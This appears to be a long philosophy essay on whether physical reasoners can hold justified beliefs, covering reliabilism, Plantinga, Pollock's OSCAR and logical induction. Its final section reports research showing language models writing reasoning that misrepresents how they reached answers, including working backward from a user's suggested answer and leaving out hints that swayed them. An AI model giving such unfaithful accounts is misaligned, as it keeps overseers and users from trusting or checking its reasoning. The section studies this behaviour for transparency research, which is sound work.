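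Even after we settle on a type of process, we need to know which cases to count when measuring its reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, discusses someone who believes whatever an image-recognition program reports. Such a program may be right on more than 90 per cent of its test images. But Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated pictures of vehicles and found that a program misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses. It classified an overturned school bus as a snowplow. Buijsman argues that we should count only inputs similar to the actual one, and take account of what the person believes. On this view, a belief about an upright bus can be justified even if the program is unreliable with overturned ones. Similarly, Tran could be justified about Socrates even if he would fail to follow an argument with fifty premises.

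### Plantinga's evolutionary argument

Reliabilism helps the materialist only if human faculties are in fact reliable. Since the early 1990s Plantinga has argued that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution should doubt this. He uses three abbreviations:

- **R**: our cognitive faculties are reliable, so that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true.
- **N**: naturalism is true, which for Plantinga means that there is no God or anything like God.
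- **E**: our faculties evolved in the way that current evolutionary theory describes.

P(R | N and E) is the probability of R on the assumption that N and E are true. The argument runs:

1. P(R | N and E) is low, or else we can't tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E, and sees that line 1 is true, has a defeater for R.
3. Anyone who has a defeater for R has a defeater for every belief she holds, including her belief in N and E.
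4. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept both N and E.

Plantinga argues against the combination of naturalism and evolution. He does not object here to evolution alone, since a God who wanted us to have knowledge could have used evolution to give us reliable minds.

Plantinga's support for line 1 starts from the fact that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever the animal believes. Beliefs might not cause behaviour at all, or they might cause it only through their neural properties, while their content has no effect, a view called semantic epiphenomenalism. In either case selection couldn't favour true beliefs over false ones. If the content of beliefs does affect behaviour, the effect could be harmful, and selection would then work against it. Even if the effect is helpful, Plantinga thinks false beliefs could do as well as true ones. He imagines a prehistoric man,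 Paul, who would like to be eaten by a tiger. Paul always runs from the tigers he sees because he thinks they are unlikely to eat him, and goes looking for a better prospect. He survives even though his belief is false.

We can combine these possibilities by writing C for the claim that the content of beliefs affects behaviour:

P(R | N and E) = P(C | N and E) × P(R | N, E and C) + P(not C | N and E) × P(R | N, E and not C)

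As an invented example, suppose that C has a probability of 0.3, and that R has a probability of 0.9 if C is true and 0.01 if C is false. The probability of R is then (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.01), or about 0.28. So someone can be confident that useful beliefs are mostly true and still give R a low probability, if she thinks that content probably has no effects.

Plantinga supports the very low figure for "not C" by comparing beliefs to coin tosses. If each of 1,000 beliefs had an even chance of being true, the chance that at least three quarters of them were true would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁷. The calculation assumes that the beliefs are independent, but many of our beliefs come from the same few faculties, so they will tend to be right or wrong together.

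### Tigers, content and further evidence

The most common objection is that true beliefs help animals survive. Oppy makes it against J. P. Moreland, who suggested that it wouldn't matter to survival if an animal saw large things as small and small things as large. Oppy replies that such animals would make systematic mistakes about what to fight, flee, eat and mate with, and animals with accurate perception would outcompete them. Evan Fales adds that brains use a lot of energy and that ours are nearly our only remarkable feature, so it would be surprising if natural selection had favoured unreliable ones.

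The example of Paul is meant to answer this, but his strange beliefs and desires combine to keep him safe only from tigers. If he generally wants to be eaten, and sometimes thinks the animal in front of him might eat him, he will soon die. People use the same beliefs in many different plans, and it is hard to see how false beliefs could keep leading to the right actions unless something adjusted people's desires for each new situation.

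A second objection is that Plantinga treats a belief's content as independent of what the belief does. Fales argues that a brain state represents heat only if heat causes it. Millikan's theory also ties a state's content to what such states have done for animals. If either is right, we can't hold the neurons and behaviour fixed and assign contents at random. Plantinga replies that, if materialism is true, a belief is a neural event, and its content doesn't plausibly enter into the causal chain. This is the same worry as the one about Tran's reason and the pears' colour, and the materialist can answer that content affects what people do. If that answer is right, C is probably true, and the calculation above gives a much higher figure.

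Other critics accept line 1 but deny that a defeater follows. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober point out that evolution sometimes has improbable results. Any particular bridge hand has about a 1 in 635 billion chance of being dealt, but a player who looks at her cards has no reason to doubt that she holds them. Richard Otte objects that Plantinga leaves out plenty of other information we have that makes R likely.

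Plantinga answers that our evidence for R comes from the faculties whose reliability is in question. He compares the naturalist to someone who believes he has taken a drug that makes most people's thinking unreliable. This person can't reassure himself by checking his own reasoning, because the drug may have damaged his ability to check. He also can't add "and I am one of the lucky ones" to his beliefs. If naturalists could add R to naturalism in this way, Plantinga says, anyone could get rid of any defeater.

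Plantinga is right that someone with a real reason to doubt all his faculties couldn't recover by using them. But people who fear the drug have evidence of what it does to minds like theirs, whereas the claim that P(R | N and E) is low depends mostly on a disputed theory about the effects of content. The objection about content therefore seems the strongest, because it gives the naturalist a reason to reject line 1 before any defeater arises.

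None of this shows that evolution made us good at metaphysics. In a version of the argument that Oppy discusses, R covers only the faculties that produce metaphysical beliefs, such as naturalism. Oppy accepts that these faculties are unreliable, since metaphysicians agree on almost nothing, but he says this is equally a problem for theists. He thinks a person can find a view more likely than not, and sometimes much more likely, while admitting that many of her other metaphysical beliefs are probably false.

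Koons extends Plantinga's argument to physics. Physicists prefer simple and elegant laws, and Koons argues that this preference gives them knowledge only if a possible law's elegance is causally connected to its actually being a law. Materialists can't allow such a connection, because it would have to lie behind the laws of nature, outside space and time. Koons quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who thought that physicists had gradually learned from the universe which kind of beauty to look for. A reliabilist could take that as an answer, since a preference that experience has corrected may be reliable. Koons would say it is still luck that the laws share a kind of beauty we can learn.

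### Trusting a computer nobody can check

Computers make it a practical question how to establish reliability without following the reasoning. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. Scientific simulations have far too many steps for any person to check.

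Durán and Formanek's answer, *computational reliabilism*, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods that show it to be reliable. This makes the researchers better off than Norman, who had no reason to trust his clairvoyance. It also starts a chain of reasons, and Durán and Formanek say that they can't tell where it ends. They name four sources of reliability:

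- *Verification and validation.* Researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate its results, usually against measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether different models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared two very different simulations of the spread of influenza in Italy.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that don't.
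- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek think this is rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three groups, covering technical performance, connection with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. To show why performance isn't enough, he uses a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 ID photos. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán argues that however accurate the program is, nobody is justified in concluding from a person's face that he is a criminal. Whether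 someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the program ignores.

This verdict seems right, but it is hard to justify by reliabilism alone. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the program were right about 95 per cent of new faces, it would meet that definition. Durán rejects it anyway, so he requires that the method make sense given what else we know. That requirement is closer to asking for good reasons than for a good success rate.

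Humphreys has a different objection, that one terrible mistake can destroy our trust in a process without noticeably changing its success rate. The Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because software that had worked well on Ariane 4 tried to store a number too large for the space available. Durán (2025) answers in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In this case, nobody had properly checked that the old software suited the new rocket's flight path. This answer helps engineers, but it makes reliability depend on more than how often a program has been right.

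### Right answers and good reasoning

Computational reliabilism covers when scientists may believe a program's result, but not whether the program reasoned well. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies partly by detecting snow in the background. If all its test pictures of wolves showed snow and none of its husky pictures did, it would get every picture right, and people who knew its record might be justified in relying on it for similar pictures. But snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) lists among the view's main difficulties that a system's internal features are indispensable.

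The same gap appears in pure reasoning. Imagine someone who follows the rule "from any premises, conclude that 8,633 is 89 times 97". The conclusion is a necessary truth, so the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, and it accepts premises about anything, as Goldman suggested a process should. But a person who drew this conclusion from the premise that Socrates is human would be reasoning terribly. She is always right because she always draws the same true conclusion. To find the fault, we have to ask whether her conclusion depends on what her premises support, which is what premise 3 was meant to capture.

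## Can a program's rules say when a belief is justified?

The American philosopher John Pollock thought that a theory of justification should list the steps of reasoning that give people reasons for their conclusions, and that we should test the list by writing it as a computer program. If this works, materialists have a stronger answer to the argument from reason than reliabilism, on which justification depends only on how often a process gets things right. They can say that a physical system's beliefs are justified when it reaches them by the right steps, and write those steps down.

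Pollock called his program OSCAR. He began the project in 1985 and set out the theory behind it in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995). He had argued in *How to Build a Person* (1989) that a machine that reasoned as people do could literally be a person.

The list of good steps can't just be a list of the valid ones. Pollock (1987), in *Epistemic Norms*, gives the example of two abstruse mathematical principles, the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma. The axiom entails the lemma, but nobody would guess this from looking at them. Someone who believed the lemma only because he believed the axiom, and had never heard of a connection between them, wouldn't be justified. By contrast, a person who believes "A" and "if A then B" may infer "B" directly by modus ponens. Requiring a further premise first would lead to Carroll's regress.

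### Reasons that hold by default

Most everyday reasoning isn't deductively valid. Suppose you stand between two clock towers, see that one clock reads 2:45, then turn and see that the other does too. You can reasonably report that the clocks agree, although you are assuming that the first one didn't jump ahead while you were turning. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls such reasons *defeasible*. They support a conclusion by default, but new information can remove that support even if every premise is still true.

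He distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If I have seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white, a black swan rebuts my conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. Suppose an ornithologist called Herbert tells me that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom I trust, tells me that Herbert is incompetent. Simon hasn't given me a reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by accident, but I can no longer rely on Herbert's word.

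### The vase under the red lamp

The best-known example of an undercutting defeater is a red light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces it to Roderick Chisholm, who held that if something looks red to me, I may presume it is red unless I learn that something, such as the lighting, is abnormal.

Suppose Tran sees a vase in a museum. It looks red, so he concludes that it is red. An attendant then tells him that a red lamp is shining on it. This undercuts his conclusion without rebutting it, since a white vase and a red one would both look red under that lamp. Finally, the curator tells him that the attendant is reading from last month's lighting plan.

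OSCAR records which claims support which others, and which arguments attack which steps. It then gives each argument a status. In simple cases like this one it needs only two rules:

- An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument attacks one of its steps. Otherwise it is undefeated.
- A conclusion is undefeated if at least one undefeated argument supports it.

The program should believe the undefeated conclusions. If Tran reasons in the same way, the statuses of his arguments change as follows:

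| Argument | Tran looks | The attendant speaks | The curator speaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vase looks red, so it is red | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |
| The attendant says there is a red lamp, so the vase's looking red is no guide to its colour | – | undefeated | defeated |
| The curator says the attendant has an old plan, so his word is no guide to the lighting | – | – | undefeated |

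To fill in the last column, we start with the argument from the curator's remark, because nothing attacks it. That argument defeats the one from the attendant's remark, so nothing is left to defeat Tran's original argument, and he may again believe that the vase is red.

The result is different if the curator says instead that there is no red lamp. This contradicts the attendant, and if Tran trusts them equally, each one's testimony defeats the other's. Pollock calls this *collective defeat*. The two rules now allow two ways of assigning statuses, one in which the attendant is right and one in which the curator is. OSCAR accepts a conclusion only if some argument for it is undefeated in every assignment. Tran's original argument is undefeated only in the second, so he should suspend judgment about the vase as well as the lamp. He could settle whether the vase is red by taking it into daylight.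 If it still looked red, he would have a new argument that testimony about the lamp could not defeat.

This gives the materialist a more detailed account of what it is to hold a belief at least partly because the premises support it, as premise 3 of the numbered argument requires. A system like OSCAR keeps a conclusion only while it has a record of undefeated support for it. By contrast, Lacy, who thinks that any two premises support any conclusion, could keep believing the vase is red whatever anyone told him about lamps. Whether the program's symbols are really about vases is a separate question about what gives physical states their meaning.

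### What went wrong when the program ran

The two rules fail in some ordinary cases, such as a notice that reads "Nothing on this noticeboard is reliable". If I believe it because it is on the noticeboard, I get a reason not to believe anything on the noticeboard, including the notice itself. If my argument for believing the notice is undefeated, it defeats itself, and if it is defeated, no undefeated argument attacks it, so by the rules it should be undefeated. Pollock's solution was to leave such an argument without a status and accept only arguments with the status "undefeated", so I shouldn't believe the notice.

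Lotteries cause more trouble. Suppose a newspaper reports that a fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. We have an excellent default reason to think that each ticket will lose. But if they all lose, the newspaper was wrong. Pollock found that his 1986 theory absurdly implied that we shouldn't believe the newspaper. On his 1995 theory, every way of assigning statuses rejects the claim that all the tickets will lose, so the argument against the newspaper always fails. We may believe the report, but we should conclude only that any particular ticket will very probably lose, not that it will lose.

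Pollock, in *Epistemology*, says that programs of this kind almost always misbehave at first in complex cases, and that philosophers working from their armchairs would often not notice. He later doubted the 1995 theory too, including the part meant to handle reasons of different strengths. OSCAR shows that someone can state such rules precisely enough for a machine to follow them and for us to find out that they are wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone has a complete and correct list of the rules.

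However much OSCAR is improved, a conclusion that has survived all its reasoning so far might still be defeated by an argument it hasn't constructed yet. Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* if it is undefeated so far, and *warranted* if it would still be undefeated after all the reasoning the system could do from the same information. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can list exactly the sentences that can't be proved in logic. A program that waited until it was certain that no proof would ever overturn its conclusion might therefore wait for ever. So OSCAR, like a person, acts on conclusions that are justified now and sometimes has to retract them.

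### Putting a price on a theorem

Pollock didn't think degrees of justification work like probabilities. If a pollster is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent answers she has recorded, the probability that they are all correct is about 37 per cent, yet she seems justified in reporting her totals.

A further problem is that the laws of probability don't help someone decide how confident to be in a mathematical claim she hasn't worked out. Under these laws, if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a necessary truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfectly consistent person would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she had never calculated it.

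*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for people and machines in this position. The standard uses an imagined market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner names a price for every sentence, and that price is her degree of belief. If she prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents, she thinks it 10 per cent likely. Meanwhile a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes new theorems.

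A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling at these prices. It is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It *exploits* the market if, across all outcomes that the theorems published so far leave open, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The standard, called the logical induction criterion, is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

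A reasoner who meets this standard can't keep making certain mistakes. Suppose a long computation can't output both 0 and 1, but the reasoner prices a share in each answer at 60 cents. A share pays $1 if its answer is right. A trader who sells the reasoner one share in each answer collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake about new computations, the trader's profits grow without limit, which the standard rules out.

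Suppose she prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for each of many digits. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells her 1,000 shares receives $200 and pays out about $100. Unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits, only prices close to 10 cents keep traders from exploiting her.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader doesn't buy or sell. Each day, their program combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and sets prices at which the large trader doesn't buy or sell. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the result for any process that publishes theorems.

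This is relevant to Van Dyk's claim that if logical relations never caused our beliefs, we could be right about logic only by luck. Nothing abstract acts on the program, yet its prices come to match logical relations, often long before anyone has proved them. This happens because a trader could make money from any lasting pattern in the program's mistakes that an efficient rule could detect.

But the main guarantees are about the long run. The reasoner's degrees of belief become fully consistent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. Other properties hold once enough days have passed, but Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how long this takes are poor, and they call the program "ultimately impractical". We could replace its prices on the first million days with nonsense, and the whole sequence would still meet the criterion. Tran won't live for a million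 days, so we can't use the criterion to judge whether his belief about Socrates is justified this afternoon. For that we need something more like Pollock's rules for individual steps.

### Does and ought

One objection to both Pollock's rules and the logical induction criterion is that a program describes what a system does, whereas justification concerns what it ought to do. We could predict from a printout of OSCAR's instructions that it will drop its conclusion about the vase when told of a red lamp, but we couldn't learn from the printout that it should. Hasker made the same contrast between physical laws and principles of inference. Pollock's own work seems to illustrate it, since when he said that OSCAR misbehaved, he was judging it by a standard that he hadn't got from OSCAR.

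Pollock answers that he already had the standard, as a skill. People who can ride a bicycle know to turn the handlebars to the right when they tip to the right, though many couldn't state the rule and nobody consults it while riding. He thinks we know how to reason in much the same way, and that *epistemic norms* are the rules that make up this skill, some of which may be innate.

We can also break our norms. On a cold morning, a friend of Pollock's drove off to Albuquerque, and he later wondered whether she had taken a coat. He thought "Oh, she must have", then realised this was wishful thinking. He says that people know better than to think wishfully even while doing it. A theory of norms therefore doesn't describe everything we do when we form beliefs. Pollock compares it to a grammar, which describes what speakers of a language know how to do and leaves out their slips of the tongue.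 He regards it as a plain psychological fact that people are moved to correct themselves when they notice they have broken a norm.

He then defines a person's belief as justified if and only if the person holds it in accordance with their own epistemic norms. In *Irrationality and cognition*, he accepts the consequence that a theory of rationality describes contingent features of a cognitive architecture (the basic organisation of a mind).

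This is a good answer to the claim that a description can't leave room for mistakes. If Pollock is right, a programmer can describe both a system's norms and how the system breaks them. It is less clear that he has explained why anyone *ought* to follow the norms. A spellchecker with misprints in its dictionary will change correct spellings to match the misprints, so a system's corrections can follow its norms and still be wrong.

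### Badly built minds

A badly built system could follow its own rules perfectly. Pollock saw that his definition seemed to lead to relativism, since two people with different norms could believe the same thing on the same evidence, and only one of them would be justified. He also thought we had nothing outside our norms with which to correct them. When we learn that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, such as judging colours in dim light, that discovery counts as a defeater under our existing norms, so we change how we reason without changing the norms.

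His solution is a theory of concepts. On this theory, a concept is the concept of red because of its role in reasoning, including what counts as a reason for calling something red and what we may conclude if it is. Someone whose norms for "red" differed from ours would have a different concept, and so wouldn't be disagreeing with us. One concept could therefore never have two conflicting sets of norms.

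Plantinga attacks Pollock's definition of justification in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*. He imagines a man with a brain lesion who, whenever he hears something that sounds like a church bell, believes that the thing making the sound is orange. In another example, alien scientists alter a man's mind so that every third number from 25 to 199 seems to him to be prime, as obviously as 5 does. Both men follow the norms that now govern their thinking, so both seem justified by Pollock's definition. Pollock has to say that they no longer have the concepts "orange" and "prime".

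Plantinga replies that this doesn't follow. Even if certain norms are essential to the concept of orange, people with other norms might still use that concept, and use it badly. Similarly, it may be part of the nature of causing severe pain that doing it for fun is wrong, but someone whose personal rules permit it can still do so. Plantinga also considers Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic who advised people to stop forming beliefs from how things look. Pollock's theory has the very implausible consequence that if Sextus had succeeded in taking his own advice, he would have lost the concepts he needed to understand it.

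Pollock's theory of concepts is more plausible for someone whose norms are bad everywhere. If a person treated any two premises as support for any conclusion, on every subject, we would have little reason to say that he had beliefs about the Spurs or about anything else. So there may be a limit to how bad a reasoner's norms can be. Local faults also tend to produce evidence against themselves. The man with the altered mind thinks it obvious that 25 is prime, but once he multiplies 5 by 5, his other norms give him a reason to doubt it. But he will count as justified if he never does the multiplication, or if the aliens have tampered with that too.

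A materialist could accept this result and say that the man reasons as well as anyone with his mind could, but lacks knowledge. This is a reasonable use of "justified", but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the rules in his head. Or the materialist could add a condition, that the rules must be ones the system is *supposed* to have. Rules produced by a lesion or by aliens would not meet it. This condition would need a naturalistic account of functions, such as Millikan's. With such an account, a program could state the rules, and the brain's history would explain why they are the right ones for it to follow. How the brain ought to reason would then depend on what its mechanisms are for, so anyone who doubts that nature contains purposes will doubt this answer too.

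### Can materialism describe its own discovery?

If people are physical systems that follow such rules, so are materialists. Jessica Taylor, who devised the argument about the encrypted mind, has proposed a test for theories like materialism. She calls a set of beliefs *self-ratifying* if it implies that the process that produced it was likely to produce correct beliefs.

Some beliefs are consistent but still unjustified. In one of Taylor's examples, a man is optimistic about the future but believes that his optimism comes from a gene that makes people hopeful whatever the facts are. In another, Beth, a psychologist, believes that people only respond to stimuli and can't reason about how the world is. If she is right, she can't have reasoned her way to her theory. In a third, Phyllis thinks that physics explains everything and that there are no minds. But her evidence is that physicists made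 observations and drew conclusions from them, which on her view nobody has ever done.

These beliefs have the same fault as the notice about the noticeboard, because accepting them gives someone a reason to distrust her grounds for them. Haldane thought materialism had this fault. If he was right, a program like OSCAR would not accept any argument for materialism.

But it is not obvious that he was. A materialist can say that scientists trusted their eyes by default, generalised from many experiments, looked for defeaters and found physical causes wherever they looked. Their brains did all this by physical means. To undercut their conclusion, we would need a reason to think their evidence was a poor guide to it, and the mere fact that their brains obeyed physical laws isn't one. Tran should stop trusting the colour he sees when he hears about the red lamp, but learning that light from the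 vase triggers cells in his retina, which send signals to his brain, gives him no reason to stop.

If something like Pollock's account is right, materialists who believe in minds and reasons can call their discovery justified. Phyllis would have to explain how anyone could come to know physics without observing or thinking.

A theory can also pass Taylor's test too easily. Beth might answer that she wrote her book by responding to one stimulus after another, and that discovery has never been anything more. A man who believes that all his beliefs come from divine revelation, including that one, also passes. The test is useful only if we also require a theory to keep the distinctions we already draw, such as the one between the juror who weighed the evidence and the juror who read his horoscope. A materialist who adopts Pollock's rules can keep that distinction, since only the first juror relied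 on an undefeated argument.

It is clearly somewhat circular to use perception and induction to find out how brains work, and then use the results to approve of perception and induction. The circularity would be vicious if the approval were one of the premises, but the people who discovered neurons didn't argue from the premise that their own brains followed good rules. On Pollock's view they didn't need any opinion about the rules, just as cyclists don't need a theory of cycling. If their beliefs were justified, they were justified before anyone checked the rules. The check is still informative because it can give a bad result, as it did for Beth. But it can't reassure someone who already has a reason to doubt all his faculties, like the man in Plantinga's example who thinks he has taken a mind-altering drug.

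It would be unreasonable to demand more. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves everything. The program of Garrabrant and colleagues achieves a more modest kind of self-trust. Over time it learns what its current beliefs are, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without falling into the usual paradoxes. Defenders of the argument from reason face the same circularity. Hasker would have to use rational insight to show that rational insight is a good guide to what follows from what.

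## Does a language model's written reasoning show what produced its answer?

Pollock's program OSCAR keeps a record of which claims support which, and it uses that record to determine which claims to accept. We can read the record to find out why OSCAR concluded that a vase is red. A language model's chain of thought also sets out steps and ends with an answer, but the answer need not have come from those steps. Similarly, the superstitious juror could defend his verdict with evidence he hadn't used to reach it.

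His defence would be good reasoning, but his verdict wouldn't depend on it, and it wouldn't mention what really moved him. We can ask the same things about a language model:

- Is the written reasoning good?
- Did the answer depend on it?
- Does it mention whatever else moved the answer?

Anyone who knows the subject can read the reasoning and judge whether it is good. The other two questions are about *faithfulness*, how closely the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers have to experiment on the model to answer them.

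### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the route from Dallas to Austin, also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Given "36+59=", the model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit. The model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

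The researchers then asked the model for the same sum in one word, and then asked how it had reached its answer. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The arithmetic in the explanation is correct, and anyone who follows it can see why 95 is right. But the model wrote it after answering, so the answer didn't depend on it, and it doesn't describe the two routes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped how it adds. Similarly, an adult who knows from memory that six sevens are 42 might explain it by counting up in sevens.

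The researchers also checked that the last-digit features affect what the model writes. The features for "6 plus 9" are active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced these features with ones for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

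A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer, but it can still misrepresent where its steps came from. In another test, the researchers asked the same model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, adding that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but internally it had got that number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

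On an easier problem that involved the square root of 64, the model always wrote 8, whatever answer the user suggested. So the square root depended on the number 64, while the "cosine" depended on the answer the user suggested. This is like the difference between the two jurors.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because their method worked on them. The examples show that a model's reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, but not how often this happens.

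### The hint experiment

To estimate how often written reasoning fails to show what produced an answer, researchers mostly use a method that Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Turpin's team compared models' answers to similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the feature affected the models' answers, but none of their chains of thought mentioned it. So the answers couldn't have depended only on the written reasoning.

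Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version of the experiment, which goes as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, say C. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to C.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

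The third step matters because if the hint didn't affect the answer, the model has no influence to report. If the answer changes when only the hint has changed, the hint probably made the difference, though the answer might have changed anyway because a model's word choice is often partly random. Young reduced this problem with settings that remove most of the randomness.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which tested models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

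Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered more:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when the answer switched |
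| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency or to an expert's opinion. They may have learned this from human writing, since many people would rather not admit that they simply went along with a professor, but we can't tell from the experiment whether that is the reason.

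Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies judged the chains of thought differently, so it would be a mistake to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found a much lower rate, with the models mentioning hints in only 20.7 per cent of trials. But this figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, and leaving out something that made no difference isn't a failure to explain the answer. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the rate to 21.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 per cent of the time.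 This doesn't show that they had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them, as Mehta concludes, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model could find it when asked without having paid attention to it before.

Many models write a long chain of thought and then a separate reply for the user, so it also matters which text we read. Using a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only about 28.6 per cent of the replies. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, found that the chain mentioned the hint and the reply omitted it in 55.4 per cent of cases. The replies need not be deceptive, since people answering an exam question also normally give the grounds for their answer rather than describe how they reached it. But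 a user who sees only the reply will usually not find out about the hint.

### What counts as mentioning a hint?

Suppose a chain of thought begins "The professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out", and continues with a bad argument for C. The text includes the professor's opinion, but no statement that this opinion influenced the answer. Similarly, the juror could say that he had read his horoscope that morning but considered only the evidence.

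Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, judged the same 10,276 cases by three methods. A search for telltale phrases classified 74.4 per cent of the chains as faithful. When a panel of three language models also judged the chains that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. The 69.7 per cent above came from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

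The methods disagreed most about the chains involving the professor. The search and panel together counted 97.3 per cent of these as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9 per cent. Of the 885 chains on which they disagreed, the search and panel accepted 883. The methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

The stricter standard is better for finding out what produced the answer, because a chain that mentions the professor and then claims to set his opinion aside misleads us more than one that never mentions him. But it relies on the judgment of a language model, which can also be mistaken. In a similar experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared their automatic judge with their own reading of the chains. Only 36 per cent of the chains that the judge counted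 as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and the judge found only 31 per cent of the chains that did.

### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable, and it argues against this assumption. Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of the case against chains of thought rests on the hint experiment, which they say counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a huge number of calculations, and no short text could mention everything that affected it. Similarly, a woman who says she went out to buy bread hasn't lied if she leaves out the advertisement that made her think of it.

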